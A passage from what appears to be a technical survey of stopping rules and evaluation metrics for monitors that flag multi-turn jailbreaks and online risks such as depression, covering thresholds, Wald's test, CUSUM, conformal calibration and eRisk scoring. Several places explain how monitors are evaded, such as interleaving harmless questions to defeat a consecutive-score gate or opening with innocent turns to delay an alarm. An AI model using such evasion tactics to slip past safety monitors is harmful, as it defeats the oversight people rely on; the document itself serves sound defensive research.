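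Researchers can test for this problem by measuring how well turn count alone predicts the label. They can also match the lengths of harmful and benign conversations, as Mishra and colleagues do in a benchmark where every conversation has eight user turns. During training, Mishra and colleagues also balance the lengths in each batch and train a second network to predict length from the monitor's hidden state. They penalise the monitor when this prediction is accurate, which pushes it to discard information about length. Albrethsen and colleagues report no such check for DeepContext, although the attacks in their test had a median of seven turns, compared with four for the benign conversations.

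Matching conversations by length excludes attacks that end early. Only about 640 of PsychoPass's roughly 5,240 successful attacks lasted the six turns needed for the equal-length test. Its result therefore applies to attacks that succeed slowly and provides little evidence about those that succeed within three or four turns, which leave a monitor the least time to act.

Matching conversation lengths doesn't remove every shortcut a detector can take, either. Sheta and colleagues first compared their jailbreaks with benign conversations written by a language model, which were mostly two turns long and kept to simple topics such as cooking and travel. The three-message version of their detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 on this comparison, but 0.76 when the benign conversations were real chats of matched length. The alarm threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial benign conversations flagged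 91% of the real ones. Real users also role-play, discuss sensitive subjects and paste in odd text.

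## Rules for deciding when to raise the alarm

A monitor also needs a stopping rule, which uses the sequence of risk scores to determine whether to raise the alarm now or keep reading. Two monitors with identical scores but different rules can raise the alarm several turns apart, or one can raise it while the other never does.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule raises an alarm the first time the score passes a fixed threshold. Longer conversations are more likely to trigger false alarms under this rule, because every turn is another chance for a mistake. If each turn of a benign conversation has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, nearly 10% of ten-turn conversations and about 39% of fifty-turn conversations will trigger a false alarm.

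A designer can allow for this by choosing the threshold from whole conversations instead of single turns. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, take n benign conversations and count how many would cross a given threshold at any point. They then pick the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. With 999 benign conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag nine of them. The average false-alarm rate then stays within the limit, provided that future benign conversations resemble the ones in the set.

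Schirmer and colleagues tested this on conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI assistant into harmful replies. The score was the probability that the conversation so far was safe, as estimated by Meta's Llama Guard. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the conversations that had gone wrong. On a second dataset, with a classifier trained for that task, it caught nearly all the cases it should have. Both tests used the same threshold rule, so the difference came from the data and the score.

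Some designers lower the threshold as evidence accumulates. Bucur and Dinu (2020), in *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text*, used data from eRisk, an annual competition in spotting risks such as depression from people's posts. Their system required 85% confidence to classify a Reddit user at first, falling to 40% as more posts arrived. Its best F1 was 0.30, against 0.64 for a leading entry in the original competition, though much of that gap may come from the classifier rather than the threshold rule.

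A falling threshold makes sense in a competition, where everybody knows which batch of posts is the last, but a live conversation has no known end. If the threshold falls just because a conversation is long, people who chat at length will trigger more false alarms without writing anything more suspicious.

### Waiting for the score to stay high

A single message can look alarming by accident, so a monitor may require several high scores in a row before raising the alarm. Suppose 5% of benign turns cross the threshold. If turns were independent, only about 1 in 8,000 sets of three consecutive benign turns would all cross it. But if the turn after a crossing has an 80% chance of crossing too, because the user is still on the same subject, the figure is about 1 in 31. The requirement then removes far fewer false alarms than it would if turns were independent.

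*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes a depression detector that raises an alarm only after three consecutive high scores. Chiu calls this rule a sustained confidence gate and reports that it suppresses false alarms caused by passing emotion, but the evidence is thin. Among 179 validation users, 20 of whom were depressed, the system raised 17 false alarms with no gate, 18 when it required two high scores and 16 when it required three.

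Nine non-depressed users had scores above 0.90 throughout. They wrote with empathy about depression, often about other people's experiences or their own past, and waiting for a third such post could not distinguish them from people who were currently depressed. Requiring repeated high scores helps when the errors are intermittent, but not when one innocent explanation lies behind every message, as with the novelist plotting a murder.

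Requiring three consecutive high scores also delays an alarm by at least two turns after the first high score. This delay matters little over hundreds of Reddit posts but a great deal in an attack that succeeds on its third turn. An attacker who knows the rule can also insert a harmless question after every second suspicious one to avoid triggering the alarm.

### Wald's test

Counting high scores treats a score just above the threshold the same as an overwhelming one. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in factories, adds up the strength of the evidence instead. It uses the likelihood ratios from Bayes' rule, but takes their logarithms so that they add rather than multiply:

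Sₜ = ln LR₁ + ln LR₂ + … + ln LRₜ

The designer chooses two error rates. The first, α, is the chance of an alarm on a benign conversation, and the second, β, is the chance of declaring a risky conversation benign. After each turn, the test takes one of three actions:

- raise an alarm if Sₜ ≥ ln((1 − β) ÷ α)
- declare the conversation benign if Sₜ ≤ ln(β ÷ (1 − α))
- read another turn if Sₜ lies between the two

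Wald showed that, for a target false-alarm rate α and a target miss rate β, the true false-alarm rate is at most α ÷ (1 − β) and the true miss rate is at most β ÷ (1 − α). With a 1% target for false alarms and a 10% target for misses, the true rates are at most about 1.1% and 10.1%.

His approximation for the average wait on a risky conversation divides the evidence the test needs by the evidence each turn supplies:

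average wait ≈ [(1 − β) × alarm boundary + β × benign boundary] ÷ average log-likelihood ratio per turn

This example assumes a miss rate of 10% and an average log-likelihood ratio of 1.1 per turn, or a likelihood ratio of about 3. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the boundaries are 4.50 and −2.29, and the average wait is (0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29) ÷ 1.1, or about 3.5 turns. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the upper boundary to 6.80 and the average wait to about 5.4 turns.

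| False-alarm rate | Alarm boundary | Average wait at 1.1 per turn | Average wait at 0.4 per turn |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4.50 | 3.5 turns | 9.6 turns |
| 0.1% | 6.80 | 5.4 turns | 14.7 turns |
| 0.01% | 9.10 | 7.2 turns | 19.9 turns |

Real waits would be slightly longer, because the formula ignores how far the last turn carries the total past the boundary. Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds a little under two turns to the wait when the evidence is strong and about five when it is weak.

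Waiting those two turns can be worthwhile. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is risky and the test catches 90% of risky conversations, about 8% of its alarms are correct at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with about 47% at a rate of 0.1%. Whether the monitor has time to wait depends on the closure turn. If the assistant would give the dangerous answer at turn 4, an average wait of 5.4 turns is too long for most attacks, however precise the alarms are.

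When turns are independent, the test has the shortest average wait of any test with the same error rates. But turns in a conversation depend on each other. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) explains that for dependent data the test is optimal only asymptotically, so this result offers little assurance for a conversation of six turns.

The test also needs likelihood ratios, which a designer has to estimate because the true ones are unknown. One way is to train a classifier on conversation prefixes and divide the odds it gives by the odds of an attack in its training data. If a fifth of the training conversations were attacks, those odds were 1 to 4. When the classifier puts the probability of an attack at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the likelihood ratio is therefore 16. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same evidence makes the probability of an attack only about 1.6%. Because the classifier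 reads the whole prefix, it can in principle learn how much the turns repeat each other. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) uses neural networks to estimate such ratios so that Wald's test can run on real sequences.

### Dropping the verdict of "benign"

Wald designed his test for an inspector who accepts or rejects a batch of goods and then moves on. A conversational monitor can rarely accept a conversation as safe and stop checking it because, as Vogt and colleagues pointed out, an offender could escape detection by opening with harmless messages. With the boundaries above, the test would accept a conversation after three turns if a harmful user were only a third as likely as a benign one to write each of them.

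A one-sided test removes the lower boundary. It can raise an alarm at any turn, but until the conversation ends its only other option is to keep reading. The guarantee changes accordingly. Let Mₜ be the likelihood ratio for the whole prefix. For benign conversations, Ville's inequality states that

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any turn t) ≤ α

An alarm threshold of 100 keeps the chance of ever flagging a benign conversation at or below 1%, regardless of its length. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% error rate per turn.

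For a benign user, Mₜ has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, because it behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays fair games without borrowing. Each message multiplies Mₜ by the message's harmful probability divided by its benign probability. Averaging this ratio for a benign user means weighting each possible message by its benign probability. The benign probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the harmful probabilities, which is 1, so Mₜ stays the same on average.

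The guarantee assumes correct likelihood ratios, so estimated ones need a further check. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-sided test to AI agents, where a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. It estimates the ratios from classifiers, records the highest ratio that each successful run in a separate set reaches, and sets the threshold near the top of those values. The method clears a run only after it ends.

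By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, this check needs at least 299 benign examples to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, and at least 2,995 for a rate of at most 0.1%. With fewer examples, the method sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm.

It is unclear whether a more complex test beats a well-chosen fixed threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues report that their test, E-valuator, caught more failures and stopped failing runs earlier than thresholds did across six datasets. Schirmer and colleagues gave both methods the same scores and found that one version of E-valuator caught the most unsafe red-teaming conversations, but the fixed threshold raised its correct alarms earlier on average. This difference in speed is hard to interpret because each method's average delay covers only the conversations it caught. If E-valuator caught some slow cases that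 the threshold missed, those cases would raise its average delay.

### Risk that begins mid-conversation

A one-sided test keeps monitoring a conversation until it raises an alarm, but harmless early turns can delay that alarm because their evidence stays in the running total. Suppose a user writes ten ordinary turns, each with a likelihood ratio of one third, and then harmful ones, each with a ratio of 3. The first ten harmful turns only cancel the ordinary ones, so the test reaches its threshold of 100 on the fifteenth harmful turn. Without the ordinary turns, it would have reached the threshold on the fifth.

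This delay has no upper limit. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which is about AI agents reusing earlier reasoning, analyses a similar rule that builds up credit from past successes. After a change for the worse, the average delay is the accumulated credit divided by the rate at which it then falls. A groomer who chats innocently for a month, or an account that somebody else takes over, could have a lot of credit when the harmful behaviour begins.

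The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, deals with this by refusing to let credit build up. E. S. Page published it in 1954, also for factories, where a machine may work well for hours before it goes wrong. The running total is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ln LRₜ)

and the monitor raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a threshold. Reassuring turns can bring the total down to zero but no further. In the example, G is still zero after ten ordinary turns, so it passes ln 100, about 4.6, on the fifth harmful turn.

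The drawback is a weaker guarantee about false alarms. Because the total restarts whenever it hits zero, a benign conversation that goes on long enough will eventually trigger an alarm. Designers therefore specify the average number of turns between false alarms. With an average of 1,000, roughly 1% of ten-turn benign conversations would trigger a false alarm, but most benign conversations of several thousand turns would.

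There is also a limit on how fast any detector can be. *Many Steps into One* gives it as approximately

worst-case delay ≥ ln(average turns between false alarms) ÷ average log-likelihood ratio per turn

and a suitably tuned CUSUM attains it. At 1.1 per turn and 1,000 turns between false alarms, the limit is about 6.3 turns. To bring it down to three turns without more false alarms, each harmful turn would need a likelihood ratio of about 10. The formula becomes exact only as false alarms grow very rare, so these figures are rough, but they show why a better stopping rule can't rescue a monitor whose turns carry little evidence. Where each step carries a lot, the limit is far lower. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory within a single AI reply and finds a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens, or fragments of text, for noticing where invented material begins, at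 a 1% false-alarm rate.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. A small network uses the assistant model's internal state to compute a risk score between 0 and 1 for each turn. The monitor converts the score to log-odds, subtracts a baseline and adds the result to a running total. When the total is high but below the threshold, the monitor simulates eight attack continuations and eight benign ones, each three turns long, and raises an early alarm if the two groups lead to very different totals.

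On their main dataset, the alarm came on average 1.11 turns before the assistant complied with the attack, with false alarms on 7.9% of benign conversations. Removing parts of the system showed what each contributed:

| Version | Turns of warning | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated continuations | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
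| Simulating attacks only | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |

CUSUM greatly reduced false alarms, but it made the system slower and caused it to miss more attacks. The simulations led to earlier alarms, but they had to include benign continuations for comparison, because a monitor that simulates only attacks can flag almost any conversation as dangerous.

The false-alarm figures are probably too low. GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations, and Yan and colleagues regenerated any in which a safety classifier flagged a turn, which removed many of the innocent conversations that look harmful.

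Yan and colleagues justify CUSUM by its proven optimality, but the proof applies to true log-likelihood ratios, which are negative on average in benign conversations and so keep pushing the total back to zero. They instead subtract the average benign score, so the increments in benign conversations average about zero and the total can drift upwards by chance. Conversations in the main dataset lasted about five turns, too few for this drift to matter much, but it could matter in a chat of several hundred turns.

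### Learned policies

All of these rules compare accumulated evidence with a boundary set in advance. In principle, the monitor should compare the expected loss from acting now with the expected loss from reading on. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A monitor that had to decide immediately should raise an alarm whenever the probability of harm exceeded 1 in 11, or about 9%. But if the next message is likely to make the user's intent clear and little harm can happen before it arrives, waiting is better even when that probability is 30%.

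When a sequence has a fixed last step, a designer can work backwards from it to find the best decision at every earlier step. *CC-AOS* (2026) points out that the best rule then changes from step to step, because the value of another observation depends on the time remaining. The calculation requires knowing how future evidence will behave, which is one reason to learn a policy from examples instead.

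*A Policy for Early Sequence Classification* (2023) trains a policy to decide when to stop, using sequences whose endings are already known. For each training sequence, the method calculates how well the classifier would have done by stopping at each step, subtracts a fixed penalty per step, and finds the step with the best result. The policy is then trained to wait until that step and stop there. Because these targets are chosen in hindsight, the policy has to learn which early signs tend to precede a good moment to stop. Other policies, including TurnGate and the grooming detector by An and colleagues, are trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend on when they act.

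Chiu's eRisk entry, Snugi-AI, directly compares a learned policy with simpler rules. In each round, the system reads a new Reddit discussion for each user and updates the estimated probability that the user is depressed. A small network then decides whether to raise the alarm from five numbers: the current probability, the round number, the amount of text so far, the latest change in the probability and the highest probability so far.

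Chiu trained the policy network on labels that marked, for each depressed user, the first round at which the classifier's probability passed 50%. In effect, the policy learned to imitate a fixed threshold on depressed users and to stay silent on everyone else. Chiu describes the policy as directly optimising ERDE50, an error measure that penalises false alarms, misses and late correct alarms, but ERDE50 was used only on the validation users, to decide when to stop training.

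Four of the five versions Chiu entered in eRisk 2026 differ mainly in their stopping rules. The test covered 523 users and up to 500 rounds. Latency-weighted F1 multiplies F1 by a factor that falls as correct alarms come later. A lower ERDE50 is better.

| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Latency-weighted F1 | ERDE50 | Median alarm round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed threshold, three-step gate | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 9 |
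| Falling threshold, no gate | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 14 |
| Learned policy, three-step gate | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 8 |
| Learned policy, three-step gate, other people's posts included | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 8 |

The falling threshold, which had neither a gate nor a learned policy, had the highest F1, 0.73. The fixed threshold and the learned policy that also read other people's posts tied for the highest latency-weighted F1, 0.70. The fairest comparison is between the first and third rows, which use the same text, classifier and gate. There the learned policy was one round faster and had a slightly better ERDE50, the measure Chiu had used to select it, but F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.69 and latency-weighted F1 also fell.

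Chiu also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, but it raised an alarm on every user. Chiu attributes this to having only 909 training users and little feedback. All five versions missed the same three depressed users. No stopping rule could have helped with them, because the classifier's estimate of their probability of depression never rose above 0.30 in hundreds of rounds.

### Guaranteeing a share of blocked attacks

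Ville's inequality and the threshold from Schirmer and colleagues both limit false alarms. A company worried about jailbreaks may want to limit misses instead, which Zhang and colleagues' Conf-Guard does. It uses an ordinary fixed threshold but sets it in a new way.

At each turn, Conf-Guard calculates a score from two parts, with low values indicating danger. The first part comes from an existing jailbreak classifier and falls as the classifier becomes more confident of an attack. The second measures how unusual the turn is. Conf-Guard converts the turn's text into a list of numbers and finds its average distance to the five most similar turns in a collection of benign conversations. Zhang and colleagues combine the parts in three ways: they add them, let either one halt the conversation by itself, or require both to agree. The monitor halts the conversation the first time the score falls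 to the threshold λ or below, and withholds that turn's reply.

To choose λ, they collect n malicious conversations and mark the last turn at which the monitor could halt each one without letting an unsafe reply through. They then pick the least sensitive threshold that halts at least γ × (n + 1) of the conversations in time, where γ is the share of attacks they want to block. With 416 conversations and a target of 90%, it must halt 376 of them. If τ is the turn at which the monitor halts a new attack and τ* is the last acceptable turn, their theorem states that

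P(τ ≤ τ*) ≥ γ

Every attack has some minimum sensitivity at which the monitor would halt it in time. If a new attack is no different in kind from the 416 known ones, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 417 places when all the attacks are ranked by that sensitivity. A threshold sensitive enough to stop 376 of the known attacks therefore stops the new one with a probability of at least 376 ÷ 417, just over 90%.

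"No different in kind" is the exchangeability assumption: shuffling the order of the conversations must not change the probability of the whole collection. The assumption applies to whole conversations, not to the turns within them, so an attacker can adapt from one message to the next. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that picks red-teaming groups at random and hires them to attack its model. Future attackers must come from the same pool, though, and nothing ensures that real ones will. The guarantee is also an average over all attacks, so a rare type could succeed nearly every time without violating it.

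The theorem holds for any score, even a bad one, because it places no limit on false alarms, and calibration uses no benign conversations. A monitor that halted every conversation before the first reply would block 100% of attacks and satisfy the theorem. Too little data can produce this outcome. With 15 malicious conversations and a target of 95%, the monitor would have to halt 15.2 of them, which is impossible, so the method sets the threshold at infinity and halts every conversation. Halting an attack several turns too soon also counts as a success, so the guarantee doesn't discourage premature alarms.

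The quality of the score therefore shows up in the false refusals. Zhang and colleagues varied γ until the monitor halted 5% of benign conversations, then measured how many attacks still obtained an unsafe reply. When the monitor could read the reply before deciding, the results were as follows:

| Source of the attacks | Assistant with its usual safety behaviour | Assistant told to comply |
|---|---:|---:|
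| Prompts by human attackers | 19.8% | 47.2% |
| Conversations generated by Gemini models | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Conversations generated by GPT models | 3.8% | 3.4% |

These results were measured at a chosen false-refusal rate, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any of them. The most successful attacks got through 47.2% of the time. For those attacks, the value of γ that kept false refusals to 5% was 0.445, which guaranteed only that the monitor would block at least 44.5% of them. For the least successful attacks, which got through 3.4% of the time, the guaranteed minimum was 97%. A company facing the most successful attacks could still require the monitor to block 90% of them, but the monitor would then refuse more benign conversations. With the same score, 19.1% of those attacks succeeded even when the monitor refused 15% of benign conversations.

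The human-written attacks were the hardest to stop. The tests that used them took benign conversations from real users, while the other tests used benign conversations written by models. The 47.2% figure is based on 89 attacks and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Much of the performance comes from the underlying classifier. On the easiest dataset, the best existing classifier let through 3.8% of attacks, compared with 3.4% for Conf-Guard at the same false-refusal rate.

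A designer who has data from both benign and malicious conversations can calibrate one alarm threshold on the benign ones to limit false alarms and another on the malicious ones to limit misses. If the threshold needed to catch enough attacks flags too many benign users, no single threshold on the monitor's score will meet both limits. The designer then needs a better score, more turns of evidence, or a response mild enough that more false alarms are acceptable.

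To test how Conf-Guard handles new attack methods, Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested it on the other three, which included Crescendo. The share of blocked attacks usually stayed above the target, but it fell below with some underlying classifiers. Three held-out strategies from a published list are a mild test, since a real attacker can keep trying new approaches until one gets past the monitor. However, recalibration takes little data. In one of their tests, a threshold based on 60 malicious conversations performed almost as well as one based on 416. A company could therefore reset the threshold soon after a new kind of attack appeared, but only after the first of those attacks had succeeded.

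## Metrics that penalise late alarms

Precision and recall are the same whether a monitor raises its correct alarms at the first message or the thousandth. To reward speed, researchers need a metric that gets worse as correct alarms come later. Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019) point out in *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* that combining accuracy and delay in a single number let research groups compare their systems on a shared dataset. Designers also train monitors to score well on such metrics. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) builds its training objective around one of them, so a flaw in the metric can carry over into the monitor's behaviour.

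### Early Risk Detection Error

Losada and Crestani introduced the Early Risk Detection Error, or ERDE, in 2016, together with a collection of Reddit posts for research on depression. Every user adds a cost, and ERDE is the average cost over all users, so lower is better. There are four cases:

- no risk and no alarm costs 0
- a false alarm costs c_fp
- a missed case costs c_fn
- a correct alarm after k posts costs lcₒ(k) × c_tp

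The factor lcₒ(k) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around a deadline o:

lcₒ(k) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

With a deadline of 5, the penalty for a correct alarm is about 0.02 at post 1, 0.5 at post 5 and about 0.95 at post 8. (At post 8, e³ is about 20.1, and 1 − 1 ÷ 21.1 = 0.95.) These figures assume that c_tp is 1, the value eRisk used in 2017, according to *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich, 2018). The penalty for a miss was also 1, so a very late correct alarm was as bad as none. The penalty for a false alarm was the share of test users who were depressed, 52 of 401, or about 0.13.

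ERDE works more like a cut-off than a gradual penalty, because the penalty rises almost entirely within three posts of the deadline, however late the deadline is. Under ERDE50, which sets the deadline at 50 posts, alarms at posts 8 and 40 both receive almost no penalty, while an alarm at post 53 receives a penalty of 0.95.

The cut-off explains why the falling threshold in Chiu's eRisk entries had a worse ERDE50 than the learned policy that used the same text. The falling threshold had fewer misses and fewer false alarms, and its median alarm was early enough to avoid a penalty, so its worse score must come from a minority of users whom it flagged around round 50 or later. Chiu had set the threshold to drop to its lowest level after round 50, just past the deadline. A user who first met the threshold at round 51 added a penalty of 0.73, most of the penalty for a miss.

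Trotzek and colleagues show how poorly ERDE can suit data released in chunks. In 2017, eRisk released each user's posts in ten equal chunks, and a prolific user's first chunk could hold 200 posts. A system that classified every user correctly after one chunk still had an ERDE5 of 10.60%, with an F1 of 1.0. A system that caught only the 18 depressed users with the shortest chunks, and ignored the other 34, had an ERDE5 of 10.61%, with an F1 of 0.51.

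### Measuring delay as a percentage

Trotzek and colleagues proposed replacing the number of posts with the share of the user's posts that the system has read. If a user has n posts in total, they put

p = 100 × k ÷ n

into the same sigmoid in place of k, and state the deadline as a percentage too. With a deadline of 20%, the cost reaches one half at post 10 for a user with 50 posts and at post 200 for a user with 1,000. Every user then counts equally, and the perfect system that decides after one chunk scores 0, as one would hope.

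The difficulty is that the penalty depends on n, the total number of posts the user writes. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at a user's tenth post. If the user never posts again, the monitor has read 100% of the posts and the penalty is 1. If the user eventually writes 200 posts in total, the monitor has read 5% of them and the penalty is close to 0. The monitor had the same evidence and made the same decision in both cases, so the penalties differ only because of what the user did afterwards.

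An evaluator can calculate this score from a finished dataset, but a live monitor cannot use it to tell whether it is early or late, and so cannot judge whether reading one more post is worth the delay. In *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) reject the percentage version for this reason.

### Latency-weighted F1

Since 2019 eRisk has also reported latency-weighted F1, which Sadeque, Xu and Bethard proposed in 2018. Each correct alarm gets a penalty that depends on k, the number of posts the system had read:

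penalty(k) = −1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−p × (k − 1)))

Here p is a constant that sets how fast the penalty grows, and has nothing to do with the percentage above. An alarm at the first post has a penalty of 0. The system's speed is 1 minus the median penalty over its correct alarms, and

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

Parapar and colleagues prefer this metric to ERDE because its penalty grows smoothly and a perfect system scores exactly 1. Under ERDE, a perfect system scores slightly above 0 because even an alarm at the first post receives a small penalty.

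Sadeque and colleagues chose p so that the penalty would reach one half at the median number of posts per user. On the 2017 eRisk data this gave p = 0.0078, which eRisk has kept. The penalty equals one half when p × (k − 1) = ln 3, or about 1.10. With that value of p, this happens near item 142, and a system whose median correct alarm comes at item 8 keeps 97% of its F1.

An alarm at the eighth post is early for an eRisk user, who may have hundreds of posts, but the eighth turn of a chat with an AI assistant may be the last. A designer can make the penalty halve F1 at turn h by setting p = ln 3 ÷ (h − 1). With h = 10, p is about 0.122, and an alarm at turn 8 keeps about 60% of F1.

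| Median correct alarm | F1 kept, half-way point at item 142 | F1 kept, half-way point at turn 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 99% | 88% |
| 5 | 98% | 76% |
| 8 | 97% | 60% |
| 10 | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 93% | 18% |

A monitor that always waited until the last turn of a six-turn conversation would lose only 2% of its F1 under eRisk's setting of the penalty parameter p. It would lose no more than that even if the assistant gave the dangerous answer at turn 3, which would make its alarms useless. Using the metric for short chats without changing p is therefore nearly the same as reporting ordinary F1.

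The setting is insensitive even on eRisk's own data. Any median from item 1 to item 14 gives a speed that rounds to 0.95 or more. Chiu's five entries all had speeds between 0.95 and 0.97, which Chiu reads as a sign that the stopping policy behaves consistently, but such similar speeds are weak evidence of consistency under this metric.

A stricter latency penalty can change which system ranks first. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes a task in which systems interview language models that play people with different levels of depression, then estimate how severe the depression is. The penalty reaches one half at 30 messages. Gong and Guecha's best run and a rival team's best run both put 55% of the simulated people in the right severity band. After the adjustment for length, the rival's run scored 0.39 and ranked first, while Gong and Guecha's scored 0.25 and ranked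 sixth. Across all of each team's runs, the rival's interviews averaged 6.0 messages and Gong and Guecha's averaged 11.5. The size of the drop is hard to explain, since a run averaging 11.5 messages should keep well over half its score under this penalty, though Gong and Guecha's best run may have asked more questions than their average.

No half-way point is right for every monitor. Sadeque and colleagues based theirs on how much people write, which may be unrelated to how soon harm occurs. For a monitor that has to stop an attack by turn 4, a half-way point at turn 10 is still too lenient.

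### Why silence and constant alarms score the same

Three runs from eRisk 2025 show how much the metrics can differ. The test set had 909 Reddit users, of whom 102 were depressed. HU's run raised an alarm on nearly every user, usually at the first opportunity, while COTECMAR-UTB's run did so on almost none. NYCUNLP's run found most of the depressed users but also raised many false alarms.

| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 | ERDE5 | ERDE50 | Latency-weighted F1 |
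|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HU, run 3 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| COTECMAR-UTB, run 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| NYCUNLP, run 4 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

ERDE5 ties the two useless runs and ranks last the only run that distinguishes between users reasonably well. This is because of the penalty it gives a false alarm. Parapar and colleagues do not state the penalty for 2025, but the 2017 rule sets it to the share of users who are depressed, 102 ÷ 909, or 0.112. That value fits the published scores. Raising an immediate alarm on every user would give an ERDE50 of 807 × 0.112 ÷ 909, or 0.10, which matches the score of HU's run. The 2017 value of 0.1296, which Chiu still used in 2026, would give 0.12.

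The ERDE5 scores then follow from the counts of alarms and misses. HU's roughly 807 false alarms add up to a penalty of about 91. Its correct alarms add about 2 if they all came at the first post, for an overall average of 0.10 per user. If a few came later, the average would be 0.11. COTECMAR-UTB's precision and recall imply four alarms, one of them correct. Its 101 misses add up to a penalty of 101, or 0.11 per user.

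NYCUNLP's run flagged about 95 of the 102 depressed users, but its median correct alarm came at post 18, long after ERDE5's deadline. ERDE5 therefore penalised most of those 95 alarms nearly as heavily as misses. The correct alarms and the seven misses together contributed about 102 to the total penalty, and some 380 false alarms added another 43, for an average of 0.16. Under ERDE50, most of the correct alarms were in time, and the same run had the best score of the three.

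The scoring rule itself makes silence and constant alarms score nearly the same when the base rate, b, is small. Complete silence gets an average penalty of b per user, and an immediate alarm on everyone gets b × (1 − b) plus a little for delay. A monitor that needs ten posts to recognise a case can't do noticeably better than silence on ERDE5, however accurate it is, because each correct alarm gets a penalty of about 1, the same as a missed case.

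Setting the false-alarm cost to the base rate causes more trouble when risky conversations are rare. In the invented example of 10,000 conversations with 20 risky ones, each false alarm would have a cost of 0.002, so 500 of them would count as much as one miss. The monitor's 84 false alarms would have a total cost of 0.17, compared with 4 for its four misses. ERDE doesn't require this choice. Trotzek and colleagues note that the costs are meant to be adjusted to the domain, and a company could set the false-alarm cost based on how a false alarm affects the person flagged.

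Latency-weighted F1 and F1 alone both put the three runs in a more sensible order. Thompson and Errecalde suggest that most teams may have done badly on ERDE with the gambling data partly because the metric doesn't suit that data, where even the negative users were at some risk.

### What the median leaves out

Speed does not account for missed cases. COTECMAR-UTB's run found one depressed user out of 102, at the first post, so its speed was a perfect 1.00. Sadeque and colleagues originally measured latency over every user at risk. Parapar and colleagues restricted it to correct alarms, arguing that a missed user produces no alarm whose delay could be measured. F1 falls when cases are missed, but multiplying it by a median can still produce perverse results.

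Catching additional users late can lower a monitor's latency-weighted F1. Suppose there are 100 risky users and neither of two monitors raises any false alarms. The first catches 40 users at post 2 and misses the rest. Its F1 is 0.57 and its speed is nearly 1, so its latency-weighted F1 is also 0.57. The second catches the same 40 users at post 2 and another 45 at post 200. Its F1 is 0.92, but its median alarm comes at post 200, where the speed is 0.35, so its latency-weighted F1 is only 0.32.

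The median can also hide slow alarms. If 51 of 100 correct alarms come at post 2 and the other 49 come at post 500, the speed is the same as if all 100 had come at post 2. ERDE avoids both problems because it adds up a penalty for each user. When the maximum penalty is 1 for both a correct alarm and a miss, a correct alarm is never penalised more than a miss, so finding extra cases late never makes the score worse. To compare two monitors properly, a reader needs the full spread of alarm times and the number of misses alongside any single score.

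### Credit for stopping too early

ERDE and latency-weighted F1 both give the best score to an alarm at the first message, whether or not that message contains evidence. In a conversation with a closure turn of 6, ERDE5 gives a penalty of 0.73 to a monitor that blocks at turn 6 and 0.02 to one that blocks at the opening question. This rewards the wrong decision for a monitor that can withhold the assistant's replies, since the first five replies would not have enabled the harm.

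Shen and colleagues count from the closure turn instead. A block at the closure turn earns a credit of 1 and a later block, or none, earns 0. They score a premature block in three ways, where η is the turn of the block and t* is the closure turn:

- no credit: 0
- linear credit: η ÷ t*
- squared credit: (η ÷ t*)²

If the closure turn is 6, a block at turn 3 earns a credit of 0, 0.5 or 0.25, and a block at turn 5 earns 0, 0.83 or 0.69. The harmful score is the average credit over all harmful conversations. In the results below, the turn-trained version is TurnGate before reinforcement learning, and Intention Analysis prompts a model to infer the user's intent.

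| Monitor | On time | Early | Missed | No credit | Linear | Squared | Benign conversations let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TurnGate | 41% | 41% | 18% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 83% |
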